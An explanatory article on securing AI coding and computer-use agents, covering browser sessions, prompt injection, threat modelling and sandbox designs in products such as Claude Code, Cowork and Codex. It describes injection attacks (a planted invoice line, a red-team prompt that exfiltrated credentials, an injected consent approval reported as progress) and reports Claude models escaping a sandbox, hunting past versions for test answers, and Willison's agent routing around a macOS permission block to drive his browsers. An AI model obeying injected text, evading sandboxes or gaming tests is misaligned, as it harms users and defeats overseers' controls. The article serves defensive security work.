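# Securing Code-Execution Agents and Computer-Use Agents: Shared Isolation and the Added Risks of Screens and Browsers

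## What code-execution and computer-use agents are

An AI agent is software that lets a language model take actions as well as write replies. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. A code-execution agent acts by writing and running code or shell commands (typed instructions for operating a computer), usually in a confined environment. Programmers use these agents to write and repair software. A computer-use agent reads a graphical screen and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling, so it can use programs that have only a graphical interface. A computer-use agent that acts only within a web browser is called a browser agent.

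Securing either kind of agent means limiting the harm it can do when the model makes a mistake or an outsider steers it. Much of that work is the same for both, since both run on a computer that can be isolated. But computer-use agents bring added risks, because a browser often keeps its user logged in across sites and a screen shows a lot of text written by strangers. The task of finding out what a company owes a supplier for the month illustrates the difference between the two kinds of agents.

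### One task, two loops

Suppose first that the invoices are text files in a folder, and the user asks for their total. The harness, the program around the model, sends the model a prompt containing the question, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to run a command that lists the folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends it back to the model. The model then requests a command that prints the files and another that adds up the amounts. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer instead of another request.

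*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model requests `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file, and receives the contents as text. One user request can lead to hundreds of such calls, and the prompt grows with each one because it contains everything that came before.

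In this arrangement, the model only requests actions. The harness executes them with its own permissions, so other software can always refuse a request before it runs. One weakness is that whatever a command prints enters the same prompt as the user's question, regardless of who wrote it.

Now suppose the invoices are on the supplier's web portal, which doesn't allow downloads by command. The model requests a screenshot, and the application around it returns one. The model finds the word "Invoices" in the image and requests a left click at a pair of pixel coordinates. The application performs the click and returns another screenshot. *Computer use tool*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, lists 17 such actions, including dragging, scrolling, holding down a key and zooming in on small print. The model may request several at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot.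 The application then has to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because the typing goes into whatever the click selected.

A click is harder to judge than most commands. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a tool such as `send_email(to, subject, body)`, whose name and arguments make its meaning clear. The action `click(x, y)` might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Shell commands can be opaque too, since a command that runs a script reveals little about what the script does, but the script can be inspected. A click has to be checked against a screen that may have changed in the meantime. In one practice task in OpenAI's computer-use guide, the model must open the details of a parcel on a fictional pickup page. The code that performs its clicks accepts only a left click inside one control, and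 it looks up the control's position when it approves the click and again just before clicking, in case the page has moved.

Browser agents can often work without screenshots. A browser keeps a structured description of each page, called the accessibility tree, which screen readers for blind users rely on. With the toolset in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can request that description and receive lines such as `link "Getting started" [ref_2]`, then click on `ref_2` without locating anything in an image. It falls back on screenshots and coordinates for content that the tree leaves out, such as embedded video. So, like a code-execution agent, a browser agent may spend most of its time reading text, in its case from whatever site it is visiting.

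### Cookies and the three places a browser can run

The supplier's portal requires a login, and the risk of the task depends heavily on how the agent gets past it.

Websites recognise a returning visitor by cookies, small pieces of data that a site gives to the browser and the browser sends back with later requests. When the user signs in to the portal with a password, and perhaps a code from a phone, the portal sets a cookie that marks this browser as signed in. Until that session expires, the portal treats requests that carry the cookie as the user's own, so an agent operating the browser can use the account without learning the password. The browser stores cookies in a profile, along with saved passwords, history and settings, and one computer can hold several profiles that share none of this data.

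A disposable remote browser starts with an empty profile, runs on a machine other than the user's, and disappears after the task. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) sets up a version of this in which a rented Linux desktop with a browser carries out the clicks and typing while the agent loop runs elsewhere. Developers can get a similar effect on their own machine with a container, a walled-off environment for running programs. OpenAI's recipe for local experiments starts the container with an option that discards its files when it stops, though screenshots saved outside it remain. Because the browser's profile starts empty, somebody has to give the agent a login to the supplier's portal before it can see any invoices.

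Some remote browsers, however, persist between uses. *Browser*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a service that keeps a remote browser open between an agent's turns, with its tabs, cookies and login session intact. The agent does not have to sign in again, but any access the browser gained earlier may still be available in later turns.

A separate local profile runs on the user's own computer but keeps its own store of cookies. Anthropic built one into the desktop app of Cowork, its agent for office work. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* suggests using it to collect a month's invoices from a vendor portal, among other tasks. Claude, the company's model, has no access there to the user's tabs, bookmarks or saved passwords. The user can copy logins across site by site, though each one makes the profile less separate. The app leaves out banking, email and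 single sign-on sites (where one login opens many services) unless the user chooses to include them.

Finally, an agent can use the user's everyday, signed-in browser. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, can connect to Chrome through an extension. According to Anthropic's guide to the extension, the agent opens new tabs, shares the browser's login state and can reach any site where the user is signed in, including Gmail and Google Docs. When it meets a login page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), it pauses and asks the user to handle it. This is user-mediated browsing, in which the agent acts through the user's own session and the user supplies pages, logins and approvals.

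For the invoice task this is the easiest arrangement, since the portal is probably open already, but it gives the agent far more access than the task needs. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) points out that people use their browsers for bank accounts, healthcare portals and social media, and that an agent added to the browser gets the same access. A user who is watching can interrupt a bad click, but the agent is still working in a session that has the user's full authority on the site.

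### How a browser keeps websites apart

Browsers held many accounts side by side long before agents arrived, and they have a rule for this called the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of `http://example.com` and `https://example.com`, which most people would see as one site but which are two origins because their schemes and ports (80 and 443) differ. Two pages in different folders of the same site share an origin. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* shows that a subdomain such as `en.normal-website.com` does not share an origin with `normal-website.com`.

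The same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin reading another origin's data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the standard example: a user has `attacker.com` open in one tab and `bank.com` in another. The policy prevents the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's page, or reading the bank's cookies. This holds even if the attacker's page displays the bank's site in a frame, unless the bank explicitly allows the contact. A person can therefore visit a dubious site without first signing out of everything else.

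The same-origin policy restricts web pages but not users, who can read an account number in one tab and paste it into another. In an ordinary browser, information crosses between tabs because the user carries it, as the University of Washington explains in its article on Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study. A browser agent with access to several tabs can carry it too. The policy was never designed to ensure that the agent does so only when the user wants it to, and browser makers have handled this problem in quite different ways.

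### Instructions hidden in content

People usually worry that prompt injection, in which a model mistakes a piece of data for an instruction, will make an agent send the wrong information to the wrong place. Suppose a user asks only for a total, but one of the supplier's invoices contains a line in small type telling any AI assistant to first open the user's mailbox and forward the latest message to a certain address. The model receives the user's request and this line in one prompt, and it may act on both.

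This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never communicates with the agent but plants the instructions in content it will read while doing someone else's task. It threatens both kinds of agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a poisoned README, which a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can load straight into the model's context even though the connector has passed an audit. A web page or text inside an image can also carry such instructions to a browser agent. Anthropic trains its models to resist these attacks and scans what the tools return, but it still tells developers that Claude sometimes follows commands found in content when they conflict with the user's.

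In direct prompt injection, malicious instructions reach the agent through the user's own prompt. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and persuaded the colleague to run it in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare an agent's actions with the user's request had little to detect, because the request included the instructions to send the credentials.

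How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent can access. The line in the invoice requesting the user's mail fails in a disposable browser that has never signed in to a mailbox, but it could succeed in the user's everyday browser, where the mailbox may be open in another tab.

### When one agent is both

Developers often combine the two kinds of agent. Anthropic's introductory example of computer use also gives the model a command shell and a text editor. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes how Claude Code can open Mac applications, click, type and see the screen without the user leaving the terminal. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends operating the screen through code, which makes the agent both a computer-use agent and a code-execution agent. The model writes a short script that moves the mouse or drives the browser, and the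 application runs the script and returns screenshots.

In these cases somebody chose the combination, but the programmer Simon Willison got it without asking. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes how he gave Claude Code, running the model Claude Fable 5, a screenshot of an unwanted horizontal scrollbar in a web application he was developing. In one line, he told it to look at the application's dependencies and work out the cause. When he returned after leaving his computer, he saw a window open in his regular Firefox and load the page. Later a Safari window opened as well. He had not told the agent to use any browser automation.

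The agent had used ordinary commands to reach the browsers. According to Willison's reconstruction, it first started the application on his machine, then tried and failed to reproduce the bug in separate test browsers. It then wrote a test page and opened it in his real Firefox. To take a screenshot of a window, it needed the window's ID number, but macOS blocked its first attempt to get this because the scripting tool lacked permission. So the agent wrote a few lines of Python that listed every window on the screen, picked out the right Safari window, and passed its number to the Mac's built-in screenshot command.

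The agent could not click or press keys inside the browser, and the faulty dialog opened only on a click or a keyboard shortcut. So it edited the application's own templates to add a script that simulated the shortcut 1.2 seconds after the page loaded. To get measurements out of the page, it wrote a small web server, had the page send the numbers there, and read them from a file. Partway through, a safeguard switched the session from Fable to another Claude model, Opus, which had the full transcript and continued using the same workarounds. The session produced a two-line fix and would have cost him about $12 at pay-per-use rates.

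Nothing Willison wrote suggests that the agent opened any of his accounts, and the fix was what he wanted. He worried about what such a resourceful agent might do if it followed an injected instruction. He concluded that "coding agents can do anything you can do by typing commands into a terminal". On a Mac, that includes opening the owner's everyday browser and taking screenshots of it.

A product's name and settings are therefore a poor guide to which kind of agent it is. Claude Code does not let a project's settings file turn on the Chrome connection because, Anthropic explains, a downloaded repository must not be able to connect the agent to the user's browser. This sensible precaution covers only the official browser tools, and Willison's agent reached Firefox and Safari through the shell. In a container with no display or browser, the same program would have been only a code-execution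 agent. The distinction depends on which commands the running system can execute, whether it can capture a screen or send input to it, and whose signed-in sessions it can reach.

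## Mapping what an agent reads, reaches and acts as

Threat modelling means working out, before anything goes wrong, who could cause harm through a system and how far the harm could spread. For an agent, the work comes down to five questions. They go best in this order, since the later answers draw on the earlier ones:

1. Who can write what the agent reads?
2. What can the agent reach?
3. Whose authority does it use there?
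4. Where can data leave?
5. Who could notice harm, and who could undo it?

What an agent reads, reaches and acts as depends heavily on where it runs, as the invoice task shows. In this hypothetical example, the user wants the month's total, and an outsider has planted the mail-forwarding line in one of the invoices.

A code-execution agent could do this task in a container that has no network access and holds copies of the invoices. A browser agent could do it in a disposable browser signed in only to the supplier's portal, or in the user's everyday browser, which is signed in to ten sites, including the portal and the mailbox.

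### The five questions applied to the invoices

The number of people who can write what the agent reads is usually larger than it looks. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an attacker's content can reach a browser agent. The attacker may run a whole website, post a review or comment on a site the user trusts, or control an advertisement or other frame inside a trusted page. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who may control any combination of screen content, retrieved content and the output of tools.

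In the container, only the supplier and anyone who could alter an invoice in transit can write text the agent reads. The portal adds everyone whose text it displays. In the everyday browser, anyone who knows the user's email address can get text to the agent once it opens the mailbox. Saved memory belongs on the list too, because Anthropic warns that an injected instruction stored there comes back every time the agent starts.

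For the second question, the list should include everything the agent can reach, whether or not the task needs it. The container holds some copied invoices, which the agent can't damage if they are read-only. The disposable browser can reach the user's account at the supplier, including its orders and delivery addresses, and, unless blocked, the public web. The everyday browser can reach ten accounts, nine of which have nothing to do with the invoices.

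An agent's authority differs from its reach, since a browser can open a mail site's front page without having access to anyone's mail. The agent in the container has only the file permissions of the process that runs its commands. The browser agents act as the user on any site where the browser is signed in.

Commands in the container can't send anything out. But the harness passes the text of the invoices to the model, so if another company hosts the model, that company receives that text. The two browsers can also open web addresses and submit forms, and the everyday browser can send mail and share documents from the user's accounts.

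The last question is the easiest to skip. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Failed calls deserve particular attention, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. The planted line could cause a failed call in the container, where a command looks for a mailbox that isn't there, but it could succeed in the everyday browser. Anthropic notes that once poisoned content has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

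| Question | Container, no network | Disposable browser, one site | Everyday browser, ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write what it reads? | The supplier, and anyone who altered a file | Also anyone whose text appears on the portal or on other pages it opens | Also anyone who can email the user or post on the ten sites |
| What can it reach? | Copies of the invoices | The user's portal account and the public web | Ten accounts and the public web |
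| Whose authority does it use? | That of a confined process | The user's, at the supplier | The user's, on ten sites |
| Where can data leave? | To the model's host, and to the user in the answer | Also through web requests and the portal's forms | Also through mail, shared files and posts |
| Who could notice or undo harm? | The user can check the total against the files and discard the container | The supplier may reverse an order; discarding the browser will not | Ten sites hold separate records under the user's name; nobody can recall a forwarded message |

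An outsider who knew that the disposable browser had no mailbox to open would write a different instruction for the agent, perhaps one that changes the delivery address. A dishonest supplier would gain less from such an instruction, because it already has the customer's records on its own portal. The risk therefore depends on who could write the text the agent reads and what each of them lacks.

Running an agent in a container does not stop an attacker from manipulating its answer. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow hijacking, in which injected text makes an agent take actions outside its task, from outcome manipulation, in which the agent performs the right task but gets a result that suits the attacker. For example, a line falsely claiming that an invoice has already been paid could produce a wrong total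 without the agent running any forbidden command, so the user has to check the total.

### How separate flows combine into a leak

The table lists what is possible in each place but doesn't show how an attack moves through it. In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a threat model for browsers with built-in agents that does. It divides the system into four trust zones:

- The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's local state.
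- Third-party servers run the model, when another company provides it.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user deals with, each a zone of its own with its own private data.
- The external network is everything else, including the attacker's sites and documents.

Every tool the agent has moves data between these zones. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes, and the invoice attack uses three. The first is INJECTION, when the planted line enters the chat context from outside. The second is CTX_IN ("context in"), when the agent opens the mailbox and private data enters the chat context from a browsing origin. If another company hosts the model, the message has now also reached that company's servers. The third is CTX_OUT, when the agent sends the message to the outsider and data passes from the chat context to the external network.

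In the remaining class, REV_CTX_IN, data passes from the chat context back into a browsing origin. An agent that follows a login link in an invoice could sign the browser in to an attacker's account, as Trail of Bits did in a test. The user might then mistakenly type private details into that account.

Each class does limited harm alone. With only INJECTION, an attacker can plant a false statement in the conversation. With CTX_OUT added, the attacker can also collect whatever the user and the agent have discussed, which may not be sensitive. With all three, the attacker can choose a private page, have the agent read it and receive the contents. Removing any one of the three prevents this leak. The container without a network removes two, because the agent has neither a signed-in site to read from nor a way to send the result.

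A browser makes these classes hard to separate because one action can belong to three of them. When an agent opens a web address in a signed-in browser, the page may carry instructions, the user's cookies may fill it with private data, and the address may contain a secret that the receiving server records. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* divides an agent's tools into read and write tools and treats write tools as riskier. By Trail of Bits' reasoning, a builder who adopts this division should count opening a web address as writing, even when the agent opens it only to read the page.

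The model also treats each website as a single zone, which is too coarse for some attacks. Zverev and colleagues point out that one site may show its operator's text, strangers' reviews and the user's private messages side by side. An attacker can trick an agent into leaking account details within the same site by posting them in a public comment. Trail of Bits found leaks of this kind too. We therefore need to establish who can write and where data can leave for the parts of a site as well as for the whole site.

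Trail of Bits wrote the model for browsers, but it also fits a code-execution agent if folders and stored credentials replace the browsing origins. A downloaded README supplies the INJECTION, a command that prints a credentials file is CTX_IN, and an upload is CTX_OUT.

### Harm without an outside attacker

Anthropic distinguishes three sources of risk: outside attackers, user misuse and model misbehaviour. Outside attackers may plant instructions or attack the software around the model by conventional means. User misuse occurs when a person directs the agent to do something harmful, either maliciously or carelessly, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for.

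Better models don't necessarily reduce the last of these. Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to write down. Its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's past versions for the answers to a coding test.

Suppose no invoice contains a planted line, but one is missing from the portal. An overeager agent in the everyday browser might search the user's mail for it, then write to the supplier in the user's name. The table's entries on reach, authority and exits apply equally to this case and the attack. Data can also cross between sites by accident. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) gives the example of a page that displays a second site in a frame. The user asks the agent to summarise the page and write the summary into a text box on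 it. The agent summarises everything visible, including the framed site's data, and so writes that data into the first site's text box.

Because agents can be misused, a company that rents out containers or disposable browsers has to treat its own users as possible attackers, which the owner of a laptop seldom needs to do. When Anthropic prepared to run code on its own servers for users of its chat product, most of the security work went into protecting those servers and keeping customers apart.

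The sources can also overlap. The prompt that a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to run came from someone playing an attacker, but the agent received it as the user's own request. A limit on the environment doesn't depend on identifying the source correctly. If a password never enters the container, the agent can't send it from there, whatever prompted it to try.

### Why the everyday browser makes a confused deputy

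In the everyday browser, the invoice attack can succeed without anyone breaking a rule. The user has allowed the agent to use the browser, the mail site correctly accepts the user's cookie, and the user may read and forward messages. The same-origin policy doesn't block the attack because no script has read another origin's data.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same problem in a much older system. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler that collected usage statistics, so the operating system let it write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

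Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the output, because it was correct when its programmers wrote it. The compiler had authority both from the user who ran it and from its licence to write in its home directory, but it could not specify which authority it was using for each file. Such a program is called a confused deputy, because it has legitimate authority that someone else can trick it into using.

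*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) applies the argument to browser agents. The user's session gives the agent its authority, text on a page determines how the agent uses it, and nothing checks whether that text should direct that authority. In one test, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said that an access review was blocking the work and told the reader to use the default positive option, but it did not say to disregard the user's task. The agent followed a link to a consent screen, where account holders decide whether to give another company's software access, and pressed "Approve access". It then reported the approval as progress.

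This happened in every undefended run, but the test server did not require a fresh login or second confirmation, as a real service might. The usual defence against forged web requests would not have helped, because it checks that a request comes from the site's genuine form, which the agent had used.

A list of permitted actions can also miss the problem. In Hossen's other test, the user told the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. One instruction in the guide was to register a web address that would receive the account's billing events from then on. Registering an address was within the task, but this address belonged to the attacker and the user had never chosen it. A rule that allows or forbids all registrations would treat it the same as an address the user had chosen.

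Hardy's remedy was the capability, an item that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user without the right to use the billing file would then have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler. Language models make this harder because they receive requests and data in one stream of text. David C calls them "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the fault. David C's article advises reducing an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, an idea that came from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

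By that rule, an agent reading an invoice should have no access to the mailbox, because the invoice's author has none. The container meets this standard fairly well. The disposable browser fails it at one site, where the agent can still act as the customer. The everyday browser fails it as long as the agent can use the ten sessions, because a stranger can exploit all of them through text the agent reads.

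### Claude Cowork needs two threat models

Many products belong in more than one column of the table. Claude Cowork, for example, runs code in isolation and can also operate the user's browser. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), when Cowork launched in January 2026 it ran on the user's computer inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, with the agent loop and the code in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. The local virtual machine remains for existing desktop deployments. On the Pro and Max plans, it serves only tasks that began on the user's device before October 6, 2026. In these local sessions, the agent loop runs directly on the computer, and only shell commands and the code Claude writes run in the virtual machine.

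The threat model for code in a cloud session is fairly reassuring, except when it comes to detecting harm. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses. It holds only session tokens that expire within hours, while the tokens for connected services such as mail stay outside it. All its traffic passes through a proxy that it can't reconfigure, and only to approved destinations. Administrators can collect records of Cowork's activity, but the security software that companies install on their computers can't monitor activity inside the sandbox.

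The browser needs a separate analysis. Anthropic tells users that isolation limits where the code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does" through the access they have granted. Cowork can use its built-in browser or, through the Chrome extension, the user's own. The sandbox's network rules don't cover the extension, so an administrator who denies the sandbox all network access doesn't stop the agent from submitting a form in Chrome. Blocking that requires a separate list of allowed and blocked sites, which Anthropic applies to both browsers.

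The split predates the cloud version of Cowork. Pluto Security analyzed an earlier, local version and found that programs in the virtual machine could not open a network connection directly, while the Chrome tools worked outside the virtual machine, in the user's real browser with its real cookies. The agent's tabs were only visually separated from the user's, in their own tab group.

The built-in browser's apparent safety advantage in the table can shrink as it gains logins. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* now describes a cookie import list in which every site starts selected, including the banking, email and sign-in sites that the import originally left out by default. The list labels these sites and puts them first. The browser also keeps its logins for later sessions. A user who accepts the whole list, or signs in to one more site each week, ends up with something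 close to their everyday browser.

Computer use, which subscribers on some plans can turn on, extends the problem to the whole desktop. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. Claude asks permission for each application, but a link it clicks in a permitted mail program may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome.

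The two threat models also have to be combined, because the code and the browser share one conversation. Suppose the planted invoice is in a folder the user has shared with Cowork. Code in the sandbox extracts its text, the line enters the conversation, and the agent acts on it in Chrome. The message leaves the mailbox even though the sandbox contained the code. Anthropic has a classifier that compares each browser action with the user's request and may catch this, but the sandbox will not. The list of what the browser agent reads should therefore include anything the code prints.

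According to the architecture overview, cloud sessions can reach the user's browser only while the desktop app is online. But the article on the built-in browser says that for tasks started on the web or a phone, a session connected to a desktop can use the Chrome extension even when the app is closed. Anyone who relies on closing the app to cut off the agent should test whether this works with Chrome as the preferred browser.

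## Isolating files and processes

Suppose the planted line in the invoice asks for the user's SSH key instead of their mail. The key is a file, normally in the hidden folder `~/.ssh`, and anyone with a copy may be able to log in to the user's servers. The agent doesn't need the key to add up invoices. But a program normally has all the file permissions of the person who started it, so a code-execution agent running directly on the user's laptop can print the key with one command.

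The harness can't protect the key just by refusing commands that mention `~/.ssh`, because a script with an innocent name could still open it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once a command has started another program, the harness can't monitor or control what that program does. In a sandbox, the operating system enforces the access limit on every process that the agent's commands start.

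### How each method stops the read

To read a file, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then opens the file or refuses. Isolation methods differ in which kernel receives the request and which files that kernel can find.

On a Mac, the usual method is Seatbelt, a sandbox that comes with macOS. The harness starts the command with a profile, a list of rules on what the command may do, and the kernel checks each request against those rules. If the profile denies reads in `~/.ssh`, a command that tries to read an SSH key there gets an error, but the user's programs outside the sandbox can still read the key.

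On Linux, coding agents commonly use bubblewrap, a tool that relies on namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. In a mount namespace, for instance, the processes see only the folders that bubblewrap has put there, so a command can't find the SSH key if bubblewrap has left out `~/.ssh`. Other namespaces can hide the computer's other processes and its network connections. Bubblewrap needs a user namespace to do this without administrator rights. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevent bubblewrap from creating one until an administrator changes a security policy.

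Linux sandboxes often add seccomp, which filters system calls by type. Seccomp can't protect the key by itself, because a request to open a file contains only the memory address of the file's name. The filter can't look up the name at that address, so it can't block one file and allow the rest. It can, however, block ways around the sandbox's other limits. Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Docker, a popular program for running containers, listens on such a socket, and Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to that socket effectively has access to the host.

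gVisor puts a second kernel between the command and the real one. This user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles system calls itself. When a command in a gVisor container asks for the key, gVisor searches the container's files and doesn't find it. The host's kernel still does some of the work, but the command can't send it requests directly and so has fewer ways to attack it.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and a simulated disk. The command's request goes to that kernel, which can't find the key because the user's disk isn't attached. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, keeps the virtual machine separate from the user's system.

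All of these methods can stop an ordinary file read. They differ most when the code in the sandbox attacks the kernel. Seatbelt, bubblewrap and standard Docker containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could give the code control of the whole computer. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to these three, but recommends full virtualisation where possible and considers gVisor's guarantees potentially weaker.

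| Method | Result of the forbidden read | Shared with the host | Start-up cost | Strength against kernel flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp) | The kernel refuses, or the command finds no such file | The kernel, and every file the rules leave open | Very low | Lowest |
| gVisor container | gVisor finds no such file | The kernel, behind gVisor, and any mounted folders | Starting a container | Intermediate |
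| Virtual machine | The machine's own kernel finds no such file | The hardware, the hypervisor and any mounted folders | Booting an operating system | Highest |

Start-up time is rarely a good reason to choose a weaker isolation method. NVIDIA notes that the overhead of virtualisation is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. The bigger drawback is usually that a separate machine lacks the user's files and tools.

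### Default rules that leave the key readable

Even the strongest virtual machine won't protect a key in the user's home folder if the whole folder is mounted inside it. A process sandbox can protect the key with one extra rule that blocks commands from reading it. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't include that rule by default. Anthropic states that sandboxed commands can write only in the working folder but can read nearly the whole computer, including `~/.ssh` and the AWS credentials file. The user has to add a rule to block reads of those locations.

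Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, said that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal SSH keys. The default rules let commands read those keys, so this protection depends on the network limits, which stop commands from sending the keys to an unapproved address. However, Anthropic points out that anything Claude reads still goes to the company that hosts the model.

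Other vendors have chosen stricter rules. GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software, runs its coding agents in the same Anthropic sandbox runtime but blocks reads of `~/.ssh`. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* (2026) describes an open-source tool that starts coding agents in a separate user account and shares only the project folder with them. In its demonstration, one command successfully writes a file into a throwaway project but fails to read a private key in the user's real home folder. Running a similar test on a sandbox takes about a minute and is more informative than knowing the name of its isolation method.

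### Anthropic's three deployments

Anthropic has used all three methods, each in a different product. In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last for one session. The user's SSH key is on a different computer, so no rule has to protect it. This works well for short jobs on uploaded files, such as the invoice total, but the agent can't work in the user's own folders or keep a workspace for the next session. Anthropic concentrated its security review on the parts it had written itself, since gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks.

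Claude Code needs access to the developer's own files and tools, so Anthropic gave it a process sandbox on the developer's machine. Claude Code originally asked permission for every write, command and network connection, and users soon became less attentive to the requests. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without a permission request, which cut requests by 84% in Anthropic's own use. The sandbox starts quickly and lets Claude Code work on the real project.

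It also has more gaps than the other two. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and a tired or deceived user may agree. Administrators can turn this option off. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, while hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments) and MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore advises against relying on this sandbox alone for unattended work, and offers a version that encloses the whole Claude Code process.

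Anthropic accepts some of these gaps because the typical user is a developer who can judge a shell command. Cowork's typical user can't, so its local version uses a virtual machine whose limits don't depend on the user's judgement. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's configuration folder on the computer. The selected folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside its kernel and would still work even if the agent gained full control inside the machine.

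At first, Cowork's entire agent ran in the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant it an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop out so that Claude could still respond after a failure and help fix it. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic says that moving the loop had little effect on security, because the machine still confines the code. The MCP servers, however, now run like any other software the user has installed, and an administrator has to decide which ones to trust. Most Cowork tasks have since moved to the cloud, but anyone building a local agent faces the same trade-off.

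### OpenAI's Codex

On a user's computer, Codex relies on much the same technology as Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists Seatbelt for macOS, bubblewrap with seccomp for Linux, and a purpose-built sandbox for Windows. OpenAI turns the sandbox on by default, while Claude Code's users have to enable theirs. Codex's commands have no network access unless the user allows it, and they can write only in the workspace and temporary folders. Some workspace folders are read-only, including those that hold Codex's settings and the project's version history. The cloud version runs in containers on OpenAI's servers and has no access to the user's computer.

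The local version leaves the SSH key as readable as Claude Code does. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the default mode lets Codex read files almost anywhere. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, users can make particular files unreadable while keeping write access to the workspace.

Windows had no equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap that suited a coding agent. For Codex on Windows, OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. OpenAI judged it a much stronger boundary but rejected it because Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the user's tools. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on Home editions.

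OpenAI's first prototype could restrict where commands wrote files, but a program could bypass its network limits by ignoring the settings that imposed them. The current version runs commands under two special Windows accounts, and a firewall cuts one of them off from the internet. An ordinary Windows account can't read another user's personal folder, so the new accounts would have blocked forbidden reads there. But that would also have broken many simple tasks, so the setup program grants the accounts read access to the user's folder, according to Wiesen.

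Hazmat uses a separate account to provide the protection that OpenAI removed. For a developer whose home folder is full of credentials, Hazmat's default is safer, though some tools may fail to find their usual settings. The two designs differ in what they let the agent read, but both, like Claude Code's, restrict where it can write.

### Failures around the sandbox

The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable in Anthropic's products. The failures came from the software around them.

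Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded somebody else's project to review it. Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, and those settings made it run an attacker's command before it asked the developer whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by having Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes the project's settings.

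An agent that can edit its configuration from inside the sandbox can similarly arrange for a command to run outside it when the user next starts the agent. NVIDIA therefore recommends preventing the agent from changing configuration files, even with the user's approval. Claude Code's sandbox protects its main settings files. Anthropic's sandbox for whole processes protects others too, but on Linux it lists the files to protect at launch, so it doesn't cover those in projects the agent creates later. Anthropic recommends reviewing such files after an unattended run.

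A mounted folder can expose files outside it through a symbolic link, which is a file-system entry that points to another file or folder. Suppose the user shares a folder of invoices that contains a link to `~/.ssh`. Software that checks the path before following the link will treat it as inside the shared folder and allow the key to be read. In describing Cowork, Anthropic warns that the software must follow the link first and then check where it leads.

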